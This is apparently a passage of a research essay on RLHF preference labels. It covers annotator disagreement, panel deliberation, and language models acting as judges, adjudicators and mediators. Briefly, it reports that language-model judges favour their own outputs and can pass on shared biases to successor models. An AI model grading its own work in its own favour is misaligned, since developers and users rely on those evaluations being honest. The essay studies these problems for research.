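Now suppose the answers differ only in length. The panel is 80% sure that most users prefer the longer answer, A, but expects a close result, with 55% choosing A if the panel is right and 45% if it is wrong. The expected share is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53, and the best gap is 0.120. A developer who instead enters the panel's confidence, 0.8, gets a gap of 1.386, more than eleven times the best gap. If the two answers start out equally likely, optimising at λ = 5 then makes A 1,024 times as likely as B, compared with 1.8 times if the developer had entered the expected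 share.

Collecting more evidence makes this mistake worse. If ten people vote 6–4 for A, and every population share was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 73% chance that most of the population prefers A. If 100 people vote 60–40, the chance is 98%. A's share of the vote is 60% in both cases, but the confidence approaches 1 as more people vote, so the developer ends up with the majority label.

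### How the wording changes the label

The two versions of the running example show how much depends on the question. In both, six of ten annotators chose A. Assume that users resemble the annotators:

| Question for the panel | A has a wrong date | Length and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is A to be the better answer? | 0.1 | May have no true answer |
| How likely is it that most users would choose A? | 0.73 | 0.73 |
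| What share of users would choose A? | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |
| What share would choose A if they knew what the panel found out? | About 0.1 | About 0.6 |

Asking what most users would choose rewards answer A for a mistake that most of them wouldn't notice. Asking which answer is "better" avoids this, but leaves each annotator to decide what "better" means. The question about informed users seems to suit a Bradley–Terry model best, because annotators answer it with a share and can still use their discussion.

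A panel can also split that question into parts. Suppose it gives a 90% chance that A's date is wrong, and expects 5% of informed users to choose A if the date is wrong and 60% if it is right. The label is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, which gives a gap of −2.14, close to the −2.197 that came from the observer's unaided 0.1. The advantage is that the developer can settle the date with a better source and test the 5% by polling people who know about the mistake.

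The poll matters because people are poor judges of how others will answer. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) asked crowd workers whether they expected other people to agree with their labels. On a factual task, the workers predicted disagreement with 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On a task about sarcasm, they did no better than chance. A panel's estimate of how users will divide over tone could be just as inaccurate.

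Annotators can follow an instruction well and still produce worse training data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to compare stretches of an agent's behaviour by one of two rules. One rule counted the reward the agent had collected, and the other measured how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour. People's choices moved towards the rule they had learned. Rewards learned from the shortfall group's choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the choices of people taught no rule, while the collected-reward group's choices led to comparatively poor results.

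A panel comparing two answers should be able to record that both are fine, because a forced choice hides that judgment even when the question is well worded. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diverse views can still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

### When discussion settles a disagreement

An annotator may be unsure of a rating, or may be sure of it and disagree with the others. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separated these cases by asking people for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. On a scale from 0 to 1, two people who both mark 0.2 to 0.8 are unsure but agree. If one marks 0.2 to 0.4 and the other marks 0.6 to 0.8, both are fairly sure but disagree.

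The researchers had workers rate the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments. To reduce ambiguity, they added context, such as the comment that someone was replying to. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, this narrowed the ranges by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for toxicity. To reduce disagreement, other workers discussed the items and wrote a guideline for each dispute. For the most disputed tenth of items, new annotators who saw the guidelines disagreed 22.2% less about word pairs and 11.2% less about comments.

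A tenth of 50 is only five items, and items chosen for an extreme score tend to score less extremely the second time. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because adding context didn't significantly reduce disagreement about the same items. It therefore makes sense for a developer to look for missing context before convening a panel.

With a clear rulebook, experts can settle most of their disagreements. Schaekermann et al. put 36 sleep technologists into panels of three, and each panel classified one patient's night of sleep in half-minute windows. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. They then took turns reviewing the disputed windows, citing written rules for each decision, and settled 63% of them after three rounds. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how many they settled correctly.

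In the earlier study of crowd workers, Schaekermann and colleagues looked at which disagreements remain after discussion. Workers first labelled texts alone, then discussed disputed ones in groups split two against one, or one against one if someone dropped out. Afterwards they labelled the texts again, with "irresolvable" as an extra option, and chose reasons for the disagreement from a list. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds that the group had agreed were about nine times lower than if nobody did. The odds were about four times lower for vague definitions and for contradictory evidence.

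This fits the idea that discussion corrects errors more easily than it changes tastes. But the workers chose their reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it.

### Accuracy where the truth is known

People change their judgments even when nobody argues with them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Experiments on the effects of discussion therefore need a control group that reconsiders its judgments without discussion.

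The 2018 study had two such groups. Workers in one reconsidered their labels alone, and workers in the other did so after learning who disagreed with them. One of the study's tasks was to decide whether a sentence says that a person lived or died in a certain place, and official guidelines settle the answer for 25 of the sentences. Only the workers who discussed their labels became significantly more accurate. The control groups were small, with 24 and 26 workers, compared with 316 in the discussion condition.

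The gain from discussion looks modest in a later analysis. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found that 47.2% of labels on 21 of these sentences were correct before discussion and 48.9% afterwards. The count includes some labels that needed no discussion, which makes the gain look smaller. Accuracy below 50% on a yes-or-no question also suggests a shared mistake. Workers kept inferring that someone had lived in a place when the sentence didn't say so, and a larger crowd would have made the same inference.

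Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, found much larger gains from discussion on a very similar task. They paired workers who had given opposite answers and let them argue in a chat. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who read one written counterargument and then reconsidered. On a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, 12 workers' accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

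Preparation probably explains part of the difference between these studies. Chen and colleagues taught their workers five rules with short names and tested the workers before letting them take part. Workers cited rules by name in 70% of discussions, although citing rules was not significantly linked to reaching agreement. The puzzles also had one best answer, which the researchers had confirmed with expert testers. Disputes about warmth have no similar standard, unlike disputes about a wrong date.

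Khadar and colleagues replaced the human partner with a language model that asked 133 annotators to explain and question their own labels. On the sentences with known answers, the number of correct labels rose from 38 to 46 out of 71. Confidence rose more than accuracy. Across this task and one on sarcasm, annotators were very sure of 57.5% of their labels before the conversation and 85.3% afterwards. One participant felt more confident because the chatbot had understood the explanation, but that is weak evidence that a label is right. A pleasant discussion could likewise lead a panel to overstate RIO's confidence.

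### Persuasion or conformity?

If annotators agree only because the minority gave in, the discussion has added nothing to the original vote. Schaekermann and colleagues checked for this in groups of three workers that had initially split two to one. These groups ended with the majority's label about half the time, and the researchers conclude that their procedure discourages groupthink.

That conclusion is too strong. The groups that didn't end with the majority's label include those that stayed divided as well as those in which the dissenter won, so the majority may still have won most of the disagreements that were resolved. The workers also had a financial reason to agree, because the researchers had promised a bonus if the whole group gave the expert answer.

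The chats in *Cicero* are better evidence of persuasion because each is between two people, so neither is outnumbered. Chen and colleagues read the transcripts of the factual task and attributed 79% of the changed answers to a convincing argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules.

Other studies give more cause for concern. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators sorted sentences by whether they were hostile to autistic people. Working alone, half of them called certain sentences ableist but not anti-autistic. When they labelled as a group, they dropped that middle category and called every sentence either anti-autistic or unrelated. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified the political leaning of news articles and then saw a GPT model's explanation. Their agreement score rose from 0.20 to 0.29 with a brief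 explanation and to 0.32 with a detailed one. A fluent explanation can raise agreement this way even if it is wrong.

A developer could test for conformity by showing half of the panels both the reasons and the vote counts, and the other half only the reasons. If the panels that see the counts give labels closer to the original majority, the counts are influencing them.

### The cost of thousands of discussions

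A SHELF workshop usually covers three or four quantities, while a preference dataset can contain many thousands of comparisons. In MultiPref, annotators diverged on roughly 3,900 of about 10,000. If four annotators reconsidered each of these contested comparisons, the times from published experiments suggest the following costs:

| Procedure | Time per person and comparison | Total hours | Cost at $15 an hour |
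|---|---|---|---|
| Read one counterargument and reconsider | 13.6 seconds | 59 | $900 |
| Discuss in a chat | 225 seconds | 980 | $14,600 |
| Discuss with a language model | 7.7 minutes | 2,000 | $30,000 |
| SHELF workshop, four comparisons in an eight-hour day | 2 hours | 31,200 | $468,000 |

The times in the first two rows come from *Cicero*, and the third comes from Khadar and colleagues, whose annotators spent an average of 15.4 minutes on two labels.

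A chat about every contested comparison therefore looks affordable for a dataset of this size, though the real cost would be higher because people in these experiments mostly judged short texts, and two long AI answers take more time to read and check. Experts also charge more; Schaekermann et al. paid their technologists $37.50 an hour. Live discussions also waste time because everyone has to be online together. In the 2018 study, 22% of the workers left before the last stage, and the researchers discarded 110 of 418 groups.

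### Learning from a small sample

A developer can first send a random sample of contested comparisons to panels to find out whether the observer target makes any difference. With 400 comparisons, the developer can estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the panels overturn the majority. If that happens in 3% of cases, the panels are probably not worth the money, unless those few cases involve serious mistakes.

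The sample should also include comparisons on which everyone agreed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of answers, reports that they tend to skip the later part of a response. Skipping wasn't linked to more disagreement, perhaps because everyone did it. If all the annotators miss an error in the last paragraph, the developer gets no warning from their unanimous vote.

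Annotators' written reasons are cheap enough to collect for the whole dataset, and they can help show which comparisons to spend the rest of the budget on. If an annotator mentions a wrong date or a broken line of code, a panel could probably settle that comparison.

The harder problem is applying the panels' decisions to comparisons they never see. One approach is to turn each decision into a guideline, as Chen and Zhang did. Forty people, each paid a base rate of $20, produced 11 new guidelines through discussion. These helped with the most disputed items but had no significant effect on disagreement across either dataset, and average disagreement rose slightly. Some guidelines were narrow, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic". Others used vague criteria, such as whether a remark is condescending, on which annotators can disagree.

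Another approach is to train annotators with the discussions. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals reviewed cases they had labelled wrongly. Those who also read experts' discussions of the cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better. A few hundred panel discussions could train many annotators this way, at least to avoid mistakes that recur.

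A developer can also train the preference model directly on the panel labels, but has to be careful about mixing them with the votes. In the wrong-date example, the vote share is 0.6 and the observer's label is 0.1. If both stay in the data with equal weight, the best fit for that pair is 0.35, which matches neither. Even if the observer's label had nine times the weight of the vote share, the best fit would be 0.15, so it is simpler to replace the vote share.

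The model might also learn an irrelevant pattern from the replacement labels. If the answers that panels reject happen to be long, it may learn to penalise length. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar problem in which reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences picked up irrelevant cues such as text format. To check for this, a developer can hold back some panel labels and see whether the model predicts them better than a model trained only on votes, particularly where the panel overturned the majority.

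A few hundred panel labels could teach a preference model that a wrong date matters more than clear prose, but the model may still be unable to apply this to a new comparison. It would have to detect that the date is wrong, and the panel labels can't teach it which dates are correct.

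## Can a language model stand in for the impartial observer?

A language model can read ten annotators' comments and look up a date within minutes, at little cost. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) paid $236.69 to send 129,770 requests to a panel of model judges. At that price, five models could judge each of the roughly 3,900 contested comparisons in MultiPref for about $36, while online chats between annotators would cost about $14,600. Their judges usually returned only a score, so a judge that reads long answers and checks facts would cost more, but probably still far less than a human panel.

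Models can also apply detailed written rules more consistently than people do. There is much less evidence that their verdicts match what an impartial observer would conclude. A model could play the part in three ways:

| Role | Inputs | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Two answers and some written principles | The model decides which answer fits the principles better | A label or a probability |
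| Adjudicator | The item and several annotators' labels, ideally with reasons | The model checks the labels against the item | One final label |
| Mediator | Each person's opinion, then their criticisms of a draft | One model drafts statements and another predicts how each person would rank them | A statement the group may accept |

The adjudicator comes closest to the impartial observer because it receives the annotators' reasons and still has to reach its own conclusion. A judge normally doesn't receive those reasons, and a mediator searches for something people will accept, whether or not it is correct.

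### Judging answers against written principles

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a short list of principles called the constitution. The language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developer trains the preference model on these choices, known as AI feedback, instead of on human votes. Anthropic originally used AI feedback only for harmlessness and still had people compare answers for helpfulness.

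Some of these documents have since become much longer, and developers use them for more than training. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe how Anthropic used a constitution to generate training data for a classifier for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. They also list safety models from OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and IBM that can apply a customer's own definition of risk.

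At Cisco, where Berlin and Swanda work, each category of harmful conversation has its own constitution. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines of required elements, exceptions and worked examples. A model takes the full constitution and a conversation as input and outputs two labels, one for whether somebody tried to cause harm and one for whether harmful material appeared.

Berlin and Swanda gave the same constitutions to human annotators and to three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1). Both groups labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. This is how many conversations per 1,000 lacked a unanimous verdict on intent:

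| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The gap is widest for non-violent crime, a broad category that includes copyright infringement, drug manufacturing and hacking. To find out why, Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. Some annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, although the rules allowed several categories at once. Others reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the constitution's tests.

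The models, too, disagreed much less when they used a more detailed text. On real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 cases per 1,000 with a one-paragraph definition and in 0.4 with the full constitution.

These figures measure consistency, which Cisco achieves by settling disputes in advance. Its staff had to decide, for example, whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The model then applies their ruling. If anyone acted as an impartial observer, it was the people who wrote the rule.

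Even with a 300-line document, the three models disagreed 191 times on the ChatGPT conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these cases and found that most were ambiguous, with each model relying on a different provision of the document. A human adjudicator could settle them only by applying a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. Mongin's impartial observers have a similar problem, since they can agree on all the facts and still rank two lives differently.

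### Clearer rules and human judgement

If judges disagree because a rule is unclear, a developer might expect a clearer rule to bring them closer to the right answer as well as to one another. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026, using three Claude models, one OpenAI model and one Google model as judges. A model split each scoring guide, or rubric, into separate criteria, and the judges applied these to a sample of items. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria that had caused the most disagreement, using the disputed items and the judges' explanations but no human labels.

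The clearest result came from news summaries that experts had rated. The judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on α, the chance-corrected measure, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change (the rank correlation went from 0.501 to 0.494). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards Han and Kim had set beforehand.

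As a control, the researchers had the same model rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the less disputed ones. This hardly affected agreement among the judges (0.572) but gave a slightly higher correlation with the experts (0.516). The difference between the two sets of edits is small enough to be chance.

According to Han and Kim, an unclear rule has several possible readings, and the judges' disagreement doesn't show which one the human annotators had in mind. Suppose half the judges take "helpful" to mean informative and half take it to mean emotionally supportive. Replacing "helpful" with "informative" in the rule will make them agree, but if the annotators meant emotionally supportive, all the judges will now use the wrong reading.

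This is compatible with Cisco's results, because Cisco's constitution defines the category, so a model that follows it is right by definition, and a person approves each change. Han and Kim compared their judges with human ratings that didn't depend on the rewritten rules. Those ratings are noisy, and Han and Kim warn that failing to detect a change doesn't prove there was none. Still, a developer who measures only how often model judges agree could easily miss that the judges share a wrong interpretation.

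### Adjudicating between annotators

The task in *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (Negi, Waskow and colleagues, 2026) was to find the opinions in reviews of laptops and restaurants. From "lobster ravioli was very salty", an annotator should extract the target (lobster ravioli), the opinion (salty) and the sentiment (negative). A harder version adds a category, such as food quality, and includes targets and opinions that the review only implies.

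Three language models annotated each review. The best of them then received the review and all three sets of labels and produced a final set. The researchers compared this adjudicator with voting rules, including one that kept only labels that were identical from at least two models. They scored each method from 0 to 100 with F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

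On the harder task, the adjudicator did better than voting at every model size. With the largest models, it scored 40.5 on restaurant reviews, compared with 28.4 for the best single annotator and 27.3 for exact voting. On laptop reviews, which have 112 possible categories instead of 12, the scores were 19.0, 15.8 and 12.1. On the simpler task, voting sometimes won, and one mid-sized adjudicator did worse than the best of the annotators it was correcting. Replacing that adjudicator with a smaller model that reasons at length before answering improved the results.

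Unlike a voting rule, an adjudicator can return an answer that nobody gave. For the harder task and the largest models, Negi and colleagues counted how often this happened:

| How the adjudicator formed its output | Share of outputs | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copied one annotator's label | 53.1% | 451 of 1,133 (40%) |
| Combined parts of different annotators' labels | 13.6% | 50 of 291 (17%) |
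| Included an element that no annotator had proposed | 33.3% | 84 of 711 (12%) |

A third of the outputs therefore contained a new element, and about one in eight of these was correct. Deleting every output with a new element would have raised the share of correct outputs from 27% to 35%, but it would also have removed 84 correct answers. On the simpler task, only 0.4% to 3.7% of outputs contained a new element.

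The 12% figure probably understates the adjudicator's performance, because an output counted as correct only if every part matched the human answer. For the review "It arrived so fast", the adjudicator named "delivery" as the target, which is sensible but wrong under the task's rules because the word doesn't appear in the review.

An adjudicator that must choose between answers A and B can still give a false reason for its choice, such as an error that A doesn't contain. Its ability to raise points that no annotator made could also be useful. If all ten annotators missed a wrong date, no voting rule could catch it, but an adjudicator with web search might. A developer could ask the adjudicator to link each reason to an annotator's comment, and have a person check any reason without a link.

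The annotators in this study were language models that gave labels without explanations. The study therefore doesn't show how well a model would weigh people's reasons, and weighing reasons is the adjudicator's main advantage over a vote count.

### Drafting a statement that a divided group accepts

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement that people with different political opinions can agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

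About five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a personalised reward model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system then holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. Near-copies of a draft can't distort the result, as they could under the Borda rule. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised statement.

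To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and the promise of a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

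The process also changed some people's minds. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the round of criticism. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer could change the voting rule to give minorities even more weight. Somebody has to choose that rule, as with simulated juries.

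Critics question both the result and the goal. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who worry that participants may have trusted the system because they wrongly thought it was objective. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the group statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas didn't treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the choices of training data, optimisation target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

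No independent team seems to have replicated the experiment. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that people allocating money to charities preferred having a model facilitate their discussions, but the study used a different system and task.

For a preference model, the Habermas Machine's more basic limitation is that it doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. In the wrong-date example, ten people could endorse a summary that repeats the mistake. The method is better suited to the version about length and tone, where it could draft a third answer that both camps like better than A or B, perhaps a short, warm reply that offers more detail.

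### AI as Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, proposes that AI could help people consult the imagined judge in Smith's moral theory. He lists three common criticisms of that judge: it shares the biases of the society around it, there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and nobody can tell in advance whether its verdict is justified. A model that has learned from many societies might reduce the first problem, and people can question it directly, which helps with the second. Tomczak thinks the third would remain even if the model could explain its reasoning.

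Smith's spectator mainly corrects for self-interest, and a language model seems to have an advantage here because it has nothing personal to lose and belongs to neither camp of annotators. But in RLHF, the answers it compares often come from the same model or a closely related one. Berlin and Swanda cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models systematically favour their own outputs when evaluating. A developer who wants a disinterested judge therefore shouldn't use a model to grade its own outputs.

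The hope that models have a broader outlook has less support, because they seem to have leanings. The models in Meta's survey gave mostly secular, self-expressive answers, and the model judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested usually favoured complying with a request when annotators disagreed over whether to refuse it. Tomczak anticipates this problem, warning that an AI without knowledge from outside our society can't be a meaningful impartial spectator.

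Tessler and colleagues looked for such leanings in the Habermas Machine. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, views moved in a consistent direction on some questions. For instance, support for making asylum policy more open rose from 39% to 51%. They checked whether groups had moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. Their estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with no effect or a moderate one. The test also compares statements with the opinions in each group, so it wouldn't reveal a bias that the participants shared with the model.

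An ideal observer should also react to the same case the same way each time. When Han and Kim repeated their requests about news summaries, GPT-6 Luna gave different scores in 24.6% of pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they ran with randomness removed, did so in 2.2%. Developers can reduce variation by removing randomness, but the verdicts may still be biased.

More fundamentally, Tomczak doubts that a machine without emotions can feel the sympathy that Smith's spectator needs. That matters less if the model only has to predict the spectator's reaction, and Kawall thinks people can predict an ideal observer's reactions. The Habermas Machine already predicts how individuals will rank statements, but people can check those predictions by asking the individuals, which they can't do with an imagined spectator.

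Tomczak wants AI to supplement people's moral judgement and leave them responsible for the decision. Someone who consults a language model about a dilemma can reject its advice, but a preference model trained on its verdicts has no independent judgement with which to reject them. Using language models to produce labels therefore gives them more authority than he proposes.

### When model judges share mistakes

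A panel of models can share blind spots because the models learn from much of the same text, often through similar training. These shared blind spots weaken the panel just as they weaken a majority vote.

Suppose three judges are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, about one in 730 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. Now suppose that something misleads all three in 6% of cases, and that their other errors are independent. If each judge is still wrong 10% of the time overall, about one in 15 unanimous verdicts is wrong.

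Several findings suggest that real judges share errors, though how strongly their errors are correlated is uncertain. On all three of Han and Kim's datasets, the three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did. On news summaries, average chance-corrected agreement was 0.707 for the Claude models and 0.578 for the small models. The groups also differed in model size, so a common developer may not be the only reason.

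Models from different companies can make the same mistake, too. Under one medical criterion in the study, a response passes only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a response that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the response should fail, but still passed it.

A developer could instead have models act out a discussion among annotators and take the outcome as the panel's verdict. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tried something similar with 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle with a known answer. A model replaced each person and started from that person's initial answer. In a comparison of 98 groups, full consensus was 34 percentage points more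 common among chat models than among people, and 44 points more common among reasoning models. The models' consensus did not indicate whether the group was right. Models simulating a SHELF workshop might therefore agree too easily on the observer's view.

### Training on a similar model's verdicts

Shared errors become more serious when a model's verdicts train its successor. Suppose a judge has a slight bias toward confident prose, learned from annotators who read for clarity. Given two equally good answers, it assigns probability 0.55 to the more confident one. The best-fitting score gap is then ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.201, and optimising a language model at λ = 5 makes the confident answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. If the developer uses the resulting model as the next judge, its bias may be stronger than the first judge's.

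Tomczak describes this risk as a self-reinforcing loop in which AI suggestions amplify the faults in people's moral judgements. The usual checks may not detect it. For example, if a new preference model agrees with its judge on 95% of comparisons, that shows it can reproduce the judge's verdicts, but not whether those verdicts are good.

Some studies of model judges have a small version of the same problem. Han and Kim note that their editor came from the same family as three of their five judges, which may have favoured edits that those judges read the same way. Negi and colleagues' adjudicator was also one of the three annotators whose labels it reconciled.

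A judge can avoid the loop by using evidence that doesn't come from a model. If it looks up the disputed date in a reliable source, the label depends more on the source than on the judge's preferences. For judgements about tone or values, the only such evidence is what people themselves report.

### Independent judges, human audits and known answers

One remedy is to use judges from different companies. Berlin and Swanda cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of models from different families did better than any single judge. Giving one model several personas is unlikely to work as well. In preliminary tests reported in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agreement between model annotators depended more on the underlying model than on the assigned expert persona.

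Disagreement between model judges can also help identify cases that need a person's judgement. He et al. started with an early set of rules for classifying what tutors say to students. Six models applied the rules to 6,595 statements, and experts labelled a selection of those on which the models disagreed strongly, explaining their reasons. A language model then used the explanations to revise the rules. Models that followed the revised rules matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for models that followed rules the experts had developed themselves over six months of weekly meetings.

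The experts' contribution seems to have been essential, because two methods that let a model revise the instructions without human labels did worse than the unrevised rules. This fits the finding of Han and Kim, who also recommend using a small set of human labels, or the original annotation instructions, to decide what an ambiguous rule should mean.

However, audits that look only at disagreements miss errors that every judge makes, so a developer should also have people check some unanimous verdicts. In the earlier calculation, one unanimous verdict in 15 was wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain about seven errors, and the chance of its containing none would be about one in a thousand. The auditors would need to judge each case before seeing the models' verdict and explanation, so that a fluent explanation doesn't sway them.

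Questions with known answers allow a more direct test, as in Cooke's method for weighting experts. A developer could take a correct answer, change one date in a copy, and see whether the judge prefers the original. With enough pairs, the developer can also check whether the judge is right about 90% of the time when it gives its preferred answer a 0.9 probability of being the better one. The test should include cases where the altered answer is clearer or more confident than the original, because a judge that favors clear writing could otherwise pass.

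These tests cover only part of the observer's job. For disagreements over length and tone, the developer can poll users and compare the result with the share the model predicted, but conflicts of values have no agreed answers to test against.

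## When may an observer's verdict replace the annotators' votes?

Whether a developer may replace annotators' votes with an observer's verdict depends on why those votes count. Coyne describes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about some matter, or exercise authority as representatives of the wider population. An observer's verdict can improve on votes that serve as evidence. It is redundant when annotators extend the designers' judgement, because the designers already know what they want, and it conflicts with votes that have authority.

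### What the votes are for

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered labellers' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Designers in this position can correct any label they disagree with, because the label's only purpose is to reproduce their view.

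When annotators give evidence, their disagreement is a reason for the designers to change their minds. The evidence can be about a fact, such as a safe dose of a drug, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

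A decision's authority doesn't depend on whether it is right. Citizens usually accept an election result even if they think the voters chose badly, and Coyne suggests that a representative group of annotators could act as a "mini-legislature" with similar authority. Jury learning, in which a moderator decides whose views should determine the verdict on a comment, comes close to this.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
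|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Usually a single choice, with disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | See whether annotators agree | Usually a single choice |
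| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement, since people may really differ | The share who say yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement or by the designers' labels | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

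Few annotators have authority in this sense. Coyne thinks a group acquires authority only if it is a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the developer also consents. The ten annotators in the running example are ordinary paid workers, so a developer who overrules them about a date isn't overriding a democratic decision, though that doesn't give the observer any authority either.

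Annotators often can't tell which role they have. InstructGPT's labellers had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, their own understanding of these words, or the community's understanding. Coyne thinks such instructions may partly explain why annotators agree so little.

### Where an observer helps

The case for an observer is strongest when the annotators' votes are evidence about a fact. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who would both like to see a film but disagree about whether the cinema is open. Alice believes it is, and Bob believes it isn't. An AI system that doesn't know whether the cinema is open can treat their opinions as evidence. If the system knows it is closed, it need not send them there out of respect for Alice's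 belief. Similarly, an annotator who gets a date wrong has no claim to have that mistake count towards the label.

If the votes are evidence about a community's views, the observer, like a pollster, can correct for a skewed sample or for people who misread the question, but has no reason to replace the community's opinion with a different one.

Under extension, an observer has nothing to contribute. Cisco's staff, for example, decide for themselves what counts as harassment in their safety labels, and an impartial observer who defined it differently would be applying the wrong rule. Coyne allows one exception, when designers want their system to follow the facts or the community's standards, whatever these turn out to be. Annotators then extend the designers' wishes by giving evidence of those facts or standards, and an observer can help them.

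The observer and the annotators conflict over who has the authority to decide. Suppose a representative panel votes 60 to 40 that an assistant shouldn't say which party has the better immigration policy. An observer reads everyone's reasons and finds the minority's more persuasive. If the developer trains on the observer's verdict, the panel's vote was only advisory, even if the developer told the panelists otherwise.

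A panel can still both represent people and judge impartially. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who thinks people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are randomly selected. A representative panel could likewise hear the arguments and then decide what an impartial observer would conclude. It would keep its authority as long as its members made that decision themselves, rather than having a facilitator or a language model supply the conclusion.

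### Who speaks for the observer?

Since nobody can ask an imagined observer what it thinks, whoever speaks for it can present their own values as impartial, perhaps without noticing.

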